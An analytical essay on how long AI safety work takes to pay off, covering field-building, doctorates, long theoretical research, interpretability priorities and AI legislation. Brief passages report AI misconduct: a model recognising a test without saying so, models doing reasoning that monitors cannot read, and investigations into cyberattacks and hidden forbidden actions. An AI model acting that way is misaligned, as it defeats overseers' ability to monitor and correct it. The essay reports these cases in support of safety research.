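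The growth rate is uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, or roughly 50% a year. At that rate, a field grows about 26-fold in eight years. But part of that growth came from public excitement about language models, which field-builders did not cause, and fields rarely keep growing that fast once they are large. The lower range therefore looks safer for planning.

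Compounding also depends on recruits training other recruits, which they can do after three to four years on the estimates above. If each supervisor produces one additional supervisor every four years, the number of supervisors grows by about 19% a year, doubling in four years and quadrupling in eight. A supervisor who takes on a newcomer today would not have produced another supervisor by the end of 2027.

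Bergal's basic case for field-building is that you nearly double your lifetime impact if you bring an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of their career. Suppose persuading and helping the friend takes six months of your work, and they become useful a year after you start. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, each success adds nine years of the friend's work, so the attempt is worth your time if it has about a 6% chance of succeeding. If it arrives in two years, each success adds only one year, and the chance must be 50%. Both figures assume that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens. Good recruiters may well manage 6%, but 50% is a lot to expect.

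More resources will not have a proportionally larger effect. Forethought points out that by 2035 governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the problem, so the best opportunities may be gone. A movement can also lose its money, energy or original values in the meantime. The sixfold figure is best read as the most that compounding could plausibly add, and it does not measure how much each unit of effort achieves.

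### Advice for university groups when time is short

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* was written in early 2025 by someone who had just attended a workshop for organisers of university groups. The writer expected human safety researchers to be largely obsolete by the time AI can do 99% of the jobs that people currently do fully remotely, and quoted a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave this milestone a 19% chance of arriving in 2025, 19% in 2026 and 12% in 2027. On those numbers, a first-year undergraduate had about an even chance of graduating too late to contribute much.

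The plan advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years, and to run selective courses with existing curricula and small gatherings of well-informed people instead of large events. Organisers who already do valuable research should protect their time and choose group activities that help their research, such as a reading group on papers they already want to read. Technically able students who could not contribute to technical safety within three years might do better in governance, where there is less to learn first. They could start by answering government requests for comment, which could influence a decision within months and would also help them find out whether policy work suits them.

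In the comments, one reader objected that the plan overrated graduate students. The reader thought that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over a two-year window. If so, academic seniority is a poor guide to how soon a recruit will contribute, and a group would do better to ask what a student could finish by next summer. The writer acknowledged in reply that undergraduates are also easier to involve.

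The second objection came from a former organiser who regretted much of the time they had spent starting a club at college. It had taken time from building skills and doing direct work, which they believed had since given them much more impact. They suggested that organisers with short timelines should put their own careers first if they could contribute directly sooner than their recruits could. The plan already partly covered this point, in a remark that the most impactful careers to come out of university groups were often those of the organisers themselves. The objection is in some tension with the survey in which a quarter of respondents credited a university group, since somebody had to give up time to run those groups, mostly to the benefit of other people's careers.

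With 2026 nearly over, the milestone has not arrived. Kokotajlo's figures gave a 62% chance of that, so this outcome does not discredit his forecast. But an undergraduate who joined a group in early 2025 has had time for an introductory course and two rounds of fellowship applications, and a group that turned such people away will have lost some of them. The plan did hedge against longer timelines by advising organisers to write things down and train successors even if they expected AI soon, since finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

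Commenters on Bergal's essay had a similar dispute in March 2026. One, who expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half of those who began studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. This commenter would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand the situation and what they could do about it. The first commenter accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who cannot contribute to research would also struggle to find mentors.

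The MATS interviews fit the first commenter's worry fairly well. Organisations expected that, within two to five years of late 2025, they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgement about which research to do. Our student would be looking for a job in 2028, early in that window. A group that still recruits beginners should probably steer them towards choosing problems, explaining results to outsiders and managing projects, rather than competing with AI systems at running experiments.

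### Quick recruiting and slow recruiting

The quickest form of field-building is recruiting people who already have the skills. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and work on AI safety full time, and runs in-person programmes for those who want to enter the field quickly. Bergal's list of projects worth starting includes events for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. A security engineer or legislative aide with ten years' experience can skip most of the steps in the table above and might supervise others much sooner.

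Experienced professionals often find it difficult to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Organisations that want experienced staff may also want proof that they understand AI risk, which newcomers find hard to give. If programmes could make the move easier, the experienced people the field lacks would start contributing sooner.

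Forethought gives several examples at the slow end, including outreach to school and college students. A 16-year-old who hears about AI safety in 2027 might finish a first degree in 2032 or 2033. Even the commenter who thought most recruiting still looked very good on short timelines made an exception for school pupils. Another example is support for candidates for state or junior national office, who can use those posts to reach more powerful ones. Someone elected to a US state legislature in November 2028 and to Congress in 2032 would enter Congress in January 2033. The chance that this would be in time is 37% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution and about 70% on Ord's.

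Building an AI safety community in China is a third project that takes many years, and it is worth more if AI arrives late, for two reasons. There would be more time to build the community, and it would matter more because Chinese companies would be more likely to be among the leaders in AI. Estimating its value from China's present position would therefore underrate it.

### Whether slow growth can wait

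Forethought argues that there are downsides to doing only the quick work now and leaving all the slow work until, say, 2030, if AI has not arrived by then. Training researchers is an example, because the field is short of people who can supervise others. More money can fund more fellowships almost at once, but it cannot shorten the years it takes to gain the experience to supervise.

Suppose the field would otherwise grow by 25% a year from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, but doesn't grow for the first three years. If it then grows at 25%, it ends up with about half the people it would have had. To make up the loss, it would have to grow by about 43% a year for the remaining five years. The field has probably grown that fast before, but from a much smaller base and with less of a shortage of supervisors for its juniors. If the usual growth rate is 10%, the same pause reduces the final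 size by only a quarter, and growing by about 16% a year afterward would make up the loss, which looks quite feasible.

More funding may soon make the shortage of people worse. One commenter on Bergal's essay expects far more money from Anthropic's staff and investors, and from a public increasingly aware of the risks. The supply of good people and projects would then limit how much could be spent well. Since training programmes take time to set up and their effects compound, this commenter wants to start them as soon as possible.

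AI itself could weaken the argument. Forethought expects that if progress is slow enough to leave a long period in which humans can still control AI workers, donors will be able to "hire" almost unlimited numbers of them without recruiting or training. These workers could then do, within a few months, much of the work that slow field-building would have supplied people for. Newcomers might also learn faster with AI tools. There would still be a shortage of people who can decide what the AI workers should do and recognise when the results are wrong. MATS's interviews suggest this is already happening in software, where senior engineers catch badly designed AI-written code that juniors often accept.

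A funder who thinks advanced AI is reasonably likely to arrive after 2035 therefore has good reason to keep funding the development of people who can lead and supervise, which is the slowest part of field-building. The case for taking in more beginners is weaker, because there are already more of them than the field can absorb, and a later funder could expand the intake again within a year or so.

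## Academic research: degrees, grants, publication and long theoretical programmes

People traditionally learn to lead research by taking a doctorate and then spending some years in a university. This is slow, as is much university work. Some of the delay comes from degrees, grants and peer review, which researchers can avoid by working elsewhere. The rest comes from the difficulty of the questions, and changing employers does little to shorten it.

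### How long a university project takes

The degree is the longest of the institutional delays. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reports in *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* that people who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2024 had spent a median of 5.6 years in the doctoral programme and 6.8 years in graduate school altogether. The median time in the doctoral programme has hardly changed since 2014. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* also gives about 5.6 years for that field. These figures exclude people who did not finish. A five-year doctorate is therefore a slightly optimistic assumption for the United States, where a typical student who starts in January 2027 and completes the degree will finish in about August 2032.

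Publication is quicker, though Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the news site Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and a rejection means starting again elsewhere. Most machine-learning researchers post their papers online before review, so readers do not have to wait.

Adoption by an AI company is the stage that varies most in length, and a company can use its own results before publishing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. One model writes a description of the activity, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and the two train together until the reconstruction is good. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model,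 and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The paper came out later, on 7 May 2026. If a university group had invented the method, a company would have had to notice it, reproduce it on its own models and decide to trust it before using it.

Suppose a professor applies in January 2027 for a grant to hire a doctoral student, who will develop a method for detecting when a model hides its aims. The assumed figures in the table are guesses, and the wait for a grant in particular varies a lot between funders.

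| Stage | Length | Dates | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to money | 9 months (assumed) | January to October 2027 | The student can apply for a place meanwhile |
| Research up to the main result | 3 years (assumed) | October 2027 to October 2030 | Part of the doctorate |
| Peer review at a fast conference | 3 months | October 2030 to January 2031 | Alongside adoption, if the paper goes online at once |
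| Adoption by an AI company | 1 year (assumed) | October 2030 to October 2031 | Alongside the rest of the doctorate |
| Whole doctorate | 5.6 years (US median) | October 2027 to May 2033 | Includes the research and the review |

If the grant, degree, review and adoption ran end to end, they would take 7.6 years and finish in August 2034. Because they overlap, the method reaches a company in October 2031, while the student is still enrolled. Interpolating on Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives about a 48% chance that this is in time, compared with 32% for August 2034. Ord's distribution gives about 78% and 65%. The student will not be a fully trained researcher until May 2033, so the project's results are more likely to be in time than its training.

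Avoiding institutional delays would help only moderately, because the research itself would still take three years. A student who started in January 2027 without waiting for a grant would get the method to a company nine months sooner, raising the chance on Kokotajlo's distribution from 48% to about 55%. A team inside the company that used its own result immediately would have it in January 2030, with a chance of about 63%.

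### What researchers gained and lost outside universities

Many AI safety researchers have chosen to save those months. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how they built a parallel system, with fellowships for training, philanthropists for funding, and preprint servers and the online forum LessWrong for publishing. They did so partly for speed and partly because universities could not afford to compete. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

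Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they were too busy, but they also gave two reasons that have little to do with time: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and they did not know how to write machine-learning papers.

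The separation has drawbacks, including delays. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers from its internal parts, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. A team that spends six months rediscovering a technique loses more time than publishing at a fast conference would have taken.

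Another problem is errors that nobody catches. A paper quoted by Transformer compares research on AI "scheming", in which models covertly pursue their own goals, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, whose researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper treats the risk as serious but raises the concern that a small, overlapping set of authors who already believe powerful AI is near will over-interpret alarming behaviour. The field also has few funders. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI in roughly two years from January 2024. Commercial interests also affect research inside companies. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, mostly for how they would look, and that this influenced which projects people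 were willing to start.

This evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it cannot show how many mistakes outside reviewers would have caught. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. Overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT so often that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. Still, a group can post its paper immediately and also submit it for review, which takes some of the group's time but hardly delays anyone else. Criticism from outside the group's circle seems worth a few extra weeks of work for a method that companies may use to decide whether a model is safe, but it may not be for a short report on a model that will be obsolete by the summer.

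### Advice to people choosing a degree or a project

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist known for originating diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, has given several versions of a talk on how young researchers should respond to the prospect of AGI. Huxiu published an abridged Chinese translation of the one he gave at a Stanford conference on physics and AI in June 2026 as *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026). The title means "Anthropic scientist: if AGI arrives within three years, does a doctorate still make sense?"

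Sohl-Dickstein's talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025) grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years. The student then described plans to finish a doctorate in a couple of years, do a postdoc and see what faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein thinks people who believe such a forecast should also use it when they plan their lives.

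The student's plan is less inconsistent than it sounds. If three years was a median, AGI could easily take longer, and a student with two years left gives up much less by finishing than a newcomer does by starting. The postdoc and the faculty job are harder to defend, because they are useful only if AGI arrives in the later part of the forecast range. A newcomer who shares the forecast is in an even worse position, because a typical degree would end more than two years after the median date.

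Sohl-Dickstein's other warning applies even if the project ends well before AGI. A researcher might work extremely hard for two years and make a big advance, then find that someone who waited two years could do the same project in three days. In the June version, a single prompt to the newest model produces a better result. The chance of finishing in time can then be close to 100% and the project still worth almost nothing. The two years of work are worthwhile only if somebody can use an early version before the newer model appears.

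He recommends targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, which can move faster, and methods that improve as computing power grows. This advice discourages open-ended exploration, a conclusion he calls horrifying but probably true. Huxiu reported that in June he suggested applying AI to other sciences, studying AI models with tools from neuroscience, statistical physics, psychology and economics, and working on AI safety, which he thinks gets fewer resources than its importance deserves.

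Sohl-Dickstein also argues that nobody can escape the risk of large disruption to their career, so people might as well choose the option with the greatest upside. This seems only partly right. People have less reason to worry about security if the risk is unavoidable, but a doctorate still leaves its holder better placed than many gambles would if AI arrives in 2045. Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that competes with universities for researchers.

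His advice about writing conflicts with the impatience that Hilton described. He uses Claude every day and hardly writes code himself any more, but he tells students not to let AI write their first drafts, because writing is how they find out whether an argument holds. A researcher who skips the paper to save a month may miss a mistake that writing it would have exposed.

### Theory that humans will not finish in time

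Some research questions would take a long time to answer in any institution. Agent foundations, for example, is the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions. It includes parts of decision theory, and its researchers hope it will eventually help people build AI that reliably does what they intend. Many of its steps must be done in order, and nobody knows how many remain. On the usual calculation, a programme that needs 30 years is almost worthless to someone who expects transformative AI within five years.

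Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this calculation assumes the wrong finishing date. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, there will be AI systems that can do alignment research or greatly speed up the humans who do it.
2. People can direct those systems towards a line of research only to the extent that they already understand it.
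3. Human work on a theory, even a "hopelessly incomplete" one, therefore adds to the directions that people can hand over.
4. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
5. So unfinished theory can be useful even if humans would have needed decades to complete it, and even if transformative AI is almost certain to come soon.

If this is right, long-term theoretical work becomes useful once an AI system can take it up, even if capable AI arrives early. This requires a period in which AI can do good alignment research and humans can still choose what it works on. A commenter proposed a more modest title for the post, to the effect that under short timelines the value of long research lies in prompting future AIs. That title describes the claim fairly, since the post does not show that the research keeps all its value.

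Step 1 looked more speculative in April 2025, when Nesov made the argument, than it does now. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This work is mostly about building models, so the figure is little evidence of whether Claude would be any good at agent foundations. Three further conditions are harder to satisfy.

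**The AI has to be trustworthy, or people have to be able to check its work.** One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the AI people want as an assistant is itself misaligned. Another thought it a fallacy to assume that AI able to give massive help with long-term alignment research would have few goals of its own, and someone replied that current systems do have few. That reply is less convincing now that companies make so much use of AI agents that act on their own for long periods. Testing cannot settle whether an AI is trustworthy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers have to rely on proxies because they cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

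A misaligned researcher could still produce a theory that humans can verify. For that reason, another commenter said that the most important things to prepare are a framework for verifying an approach and evidence about whether it will work. The same commenter would keep some topics for humans, such as how to hide things from an AI, and anything that is hard to explain or judge. Theorists who follow this advice would spend less time trying to prove the next theorem and more time stating what a solution must achieve and how to tell if a proposed solution has failed.

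**Someone has to spend computing power on the agenda.** A commenter pointed out that AI companies' leaders may decide what their automated researchers work on, so an unfashionable theory might never be pursued. Theorists would then need to make a credible case to people well outside their field, which is hard when they publish mainly for one another. They might also want credentials that would get them hired to supervise AI agents. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that no company keeps its lead for long and that anyone can prompt a nearly state-of-the-art model to work on their own ideas. The first replied that companies with automated research would keep most of their computing power for themselves. A third participant added that these companies might stop selling their best models, and that once progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean a gap like that between GPT-2 and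 GPT-4.

Events since then support parts of both positions. Outsiders can still buy access to very capable models, and theory probably needs less computing power than experiments. But Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic has postponed some releases because its safeguards were not strong enough, so outsiders will have to wait for those models. The company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work and plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Someone could use those two weeks to run neglected safety agendas on the new model. Only agendas that are ready on the first day would benefit, so there is a practical reason to write down unfinished theory clearly.

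If today's agent foundations is fundamentally flawed, handing it to AI researchers could entrench the flaw. A commenter who raised this danger would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. Having many fast researchers makes the problem worse, because they can build a lot on a mistaken premise before any human notices. But they could also find the mistake sooner, provided they are told to look for it.

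### A tenfold loss

That last commenter accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term research by about a factor of ten, partly because time spent on deep theory can't be spent on testing current models or on policy. The commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory would welcome an argument that it still matters.

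The factor of ten has no data behind it, but it helps show how much the dispute matters. Suppose a theory would take humans 20 years, and there is a 20% chance that transformative AI takes longer than that. If only human completion counts, the project keeps 20% of its value. If AI can take over the theory in the other 80% of cases, and the work is then worth a tenth as much, the total rises to 28% (20% + 8%). With only a 5% chance that AI arrives that late, the total rises from 5% to 14.5%. Even with the critic's factor of ten, Nesov's argument nearly triples the value of the theory for someone with short timelines.

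That alone doesn't make the theory competitive. If completed, the project would still have to be about seven times as valuable as one that produced results immediately, or between three and four times as valuable in the less extreme case. A few people with an unusual talent for theory may well meet that standard. For someone about equally good at theory and at testing models, testing looks better.

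The argument also changes which theoretical work comes first. Commenters suggested doing the conceptually hardest work now and putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. One compared this to research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data about very slow processes. An AI that arrives in 2030 can analyse 20 years of records in an afternoon, but people must already have spent those 20 years collecting them.

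### What the results in mathematics add

In August 2025 Sohl-Dickstein thought it quite likely that models would solve open theoretical problems in mathematics within about six months. By June 2026, Huxiu reports, he was saying that over roughly the previous seven months they had begun to solve some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. These results support Nesov's central idea in one way, because AI very quickly solved problems that humans had stated, in some cases generations earlier, but had been unable to solve. Anyone who had dismissed such a problem in 2020 because humans would need another 50 years would have been wrong about when the answer would come.

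The comparison is weaker for alignment theory because mathematicians had already stated the Erdős problems precisely, which is the step alignment theorists find hardest. In agent foundations, much of the difficulty lies in finding definitions that fit real AI systems, and a correct proof about an unsuitable definition would not make any system safer. Mathematicians can also check a proof step by step, or have a computer do so, whether or not they trust whoever produced it. Alignment theorists have no such check for whether a formal definition of "goal" describes what a trained neural network will do.

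If AI can solve a problem once it is well stated, human progress towards the solution may add little, because the AI can redo it in an hour. A theorist's lasting contribution would then be choosing and stating the problem. This fits Nesov's emphasis on "deconfusing" a subject, but it suggests that a theorist with short timelines should pose five questions clearly rather than pursue one halfway to an answer.

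Finally, mathematics probably benefited from having famous problems. A company that solves one gets worldwide attention, which is a good reason to devote computing power to it. Few people outside AI safety would notice a solution to an obscure problem in decision theory, so the people who want one still have to persuade somebody to run the search.

### Anthropic's interpretability team shortens its horizon

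Interpretability is a long research programme whose own supporters expected powerful AI soon. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. According to a Greek news report on the essay, Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Anthropic θέλει να ανοίξει το «μαύρο κουτί»*, he wanted Anthropic to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, and thought that something like a brain scan of a frontier model might take 5 to 10 years. He had also said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data centre" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the brain scan would have come between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after such AI.

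Mechanistic interpretability research was also running into trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains what happened for lay readers. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as a neuron for cats, and failed. In 2023 they had early success using smaller AI systems to map combinations of neurons, which they called features. By 2024–2025, techniques that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams were producing different maps of the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to something unrelated. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical purposes such as lie detection, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

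*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that directly affect whether AI goes well. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail.

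Lindsey gives present needs as a main reason. Developers have relied heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that models don't write down. Anthropic has also had to investigate misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

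The other reason is that some goals have proved easier than others. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms remains difficult, but translating its internal activity into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The change is therefore not simply a bet on short timelines. A team that expected transformative AI in 2045 might make the same choice if its models were misbehaving now and its long-term programme had stalled. Even an 18-month project that starts in December 2026 will not finish until June 2028, which could easily be too late on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

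The timing may also turn out to be unlucky. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that neural networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In an old image model that had shaped the field's views, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is now that researchers can understand most neurons in even the largest language models.

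Some people at OpenAI considered the essay a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi calls it an important advance that makes some tasks look easier, but he does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years on tools for untangling networks that were not very tangled. That would be an example of a long research agenda pointing the wrong way, and a large team of AI researchers given the same agenda in 2024 might have pursued it much further. Less tangled networks could also take fewer years to explain fully than seemed necessary when Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned away from that goal.

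Universities could continue some of the research that companies have stopped. Goodfire's preliminary audits used Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, so a doctoral student can test the claims without a company's permission. A student who starts in 2027 is unlikely to explain a whole frontier model before graduating. But a careful account of which methods work on open models, and how to tell a true explanation from a plausible one, could be ready within two or three years and would give AI researchers something definite to build on.

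## Legislation: from first draft to enforced duty

The payoff lag for a law lasts until a company has to do something differently, and it has six stages. An event or campaign puts the problem on the political agenda. Someone drafts a bill. The legislature passes it, and usually a president or governor signs it. The law sets a start date for each duty, officials publish guidance on how to comply, and a regulator or court acts against companies that don't comply.

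The table dates these stages for two finished laws and one American proposal, assuming that the president signs the proposal on 1 July 2027.

| Stage | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 1047 and SB 53 | US SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | White paper, February 2020 | SB 1047, February to September 2024 | New cyber capabilities and security incidents, April to July 2026 |
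| Draft | April 2021 | January 2025 | December 2026 |
| Passage | In force August 2024 | Signed September 2025 | July 2027 (assumed) |
| Start date | December 2027 and August 2028 | January 2026 | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties January 2029 |
| Guidance | Technical standards, running late | Little needed, as companies write their own frameworks | Government safety standards, not yet written |
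| Enforcement | Mostly national regulators | State attorney general | Commerce Department |
| From draft to duty | 6 years 8 months, or 7 years 4 months | 12 months | 25 months |

### Europe and California

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside medical devices. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026 for the first kind and August 2027 for the second. But the technical standards for compliance were late, and an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. About half of the roughly seven years between proposal and compliance therefore comes after the Act came into force.

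Seven years is too pessimistic for rules about the most advanced models. The 2021 proposal had little to do with systems like ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and those duties started in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy specialist Anton Leicht (2024) writes that safety advocates had mainly pushed for these duties. The advocates saved time by seeking changes to a bill already under negotiation. But they also had to help rescue the whole Act when it nearly failed, and Leicht thinks this associated them with parts of it that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

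California was much faster. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from January 2026, to hire outside auditors. Its replacement, SB 53, was narrower. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* dates SB 53's introduction to 7 January 2025, its signature to 29 September and its start to 1 January 2026. The process took just under a year, or about 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

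A draft of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September the bill no longer included the audits, and the committee's later analysis lists them among several things that legislators removed to satisfy opponents. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2025, was describing the earlier draft when he remarked that SB 53's rules would not fully take effect until 2030.

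The final law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), therefore delays no duty until 2030. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Somebody who relied on Dickens's remark would have predicted the law's effects four years too late. The law could take effect quickly partly because it requires less of companies. They write their own frameworks, so there was no need to wait for officials to write standards, and the state does not set the level of safety.

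Legislators can also move a start date after passing a law, as they did in Europe. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) reports that California delayed its AI Transparency Act, which was to begin in January 2026. The start date in a statute is best treated as the earliest likely date.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

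Of the three bills, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government-set standards. It is the only one of the three to deal directly with pacing, deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, short of a full pause. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, could cap the rate of growth and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

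None of the three is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act appeared as a discussion draft on 2 December and Schiff introduced his bill the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

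If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Most other measures would start 18 months later, on 1 January 2029. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives a 72% chance that those measures would start in time, and Ord's gives about 90%. Lifland and colleagues published no figure for that date, but if the risk in their November forecast continued at the same rate through 2028, the chance would be roughly 14–46%.

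Those percentages are for AI that surpasses experts or transforms society. The limits on automated research would have to take effect before companies hand their research over to AI, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. If they are right, these limits, the Act's most distinctive power, would come more than a year late, and only the emergency orders could help in time. A new president also takes office on 20 January 2029, so an administration that had no part in the law would do nearly all of the enforcing.

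### Sixty votes, and then a veto

A mid-2027 signature is an optimistic assumption. Opponents can block a final Senate vote on most bills indefinitely (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republican votes. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks they could probably get those votes for an AI bill, since several Republican senators have helped lead the push for action.

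The president can then veto the bill, and Donald Trump has opposed binding AI regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects this to be very hard at present levels of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules so much that they are of little use.

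If a veto holds and the next president signs the same bill in July 2029, its main duties would start in January 2031. The chance that they start in time would fall from 72% to about 55% on Kokotajlo's distribution, and from about 90% to 80% on Ord's.

For legislation, the calculation must also include the chance that the bill passes. If, purely for illustration, the SAFE AI Act had a 25% chance of becoming law by mid-2027, its main duties would have about an 18% chance of being enacted and taking effect in time on Kokotajlo's figures (25% × 72%). That is probably a little high. Wiblin guesses that getting a supermajority would require another shock at least as great as this year's incidents, and such shocks are more likely if AI is advancing quickly, which is when an 18-month wait does the most harm.

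### Faster legal routes

**State law.** New York and Illinois are following California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary, in *United States*, of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for state-set safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. A bill introduced in January 2027 that kept to SB 53's calendar would take effect in January 2028, a year before most of the SAFE AI Act would under the assumptions above. With a two-thirds vote, California's legislature can make a law effective as soon as the governor signs it. Newsom leaves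 office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any such bill.

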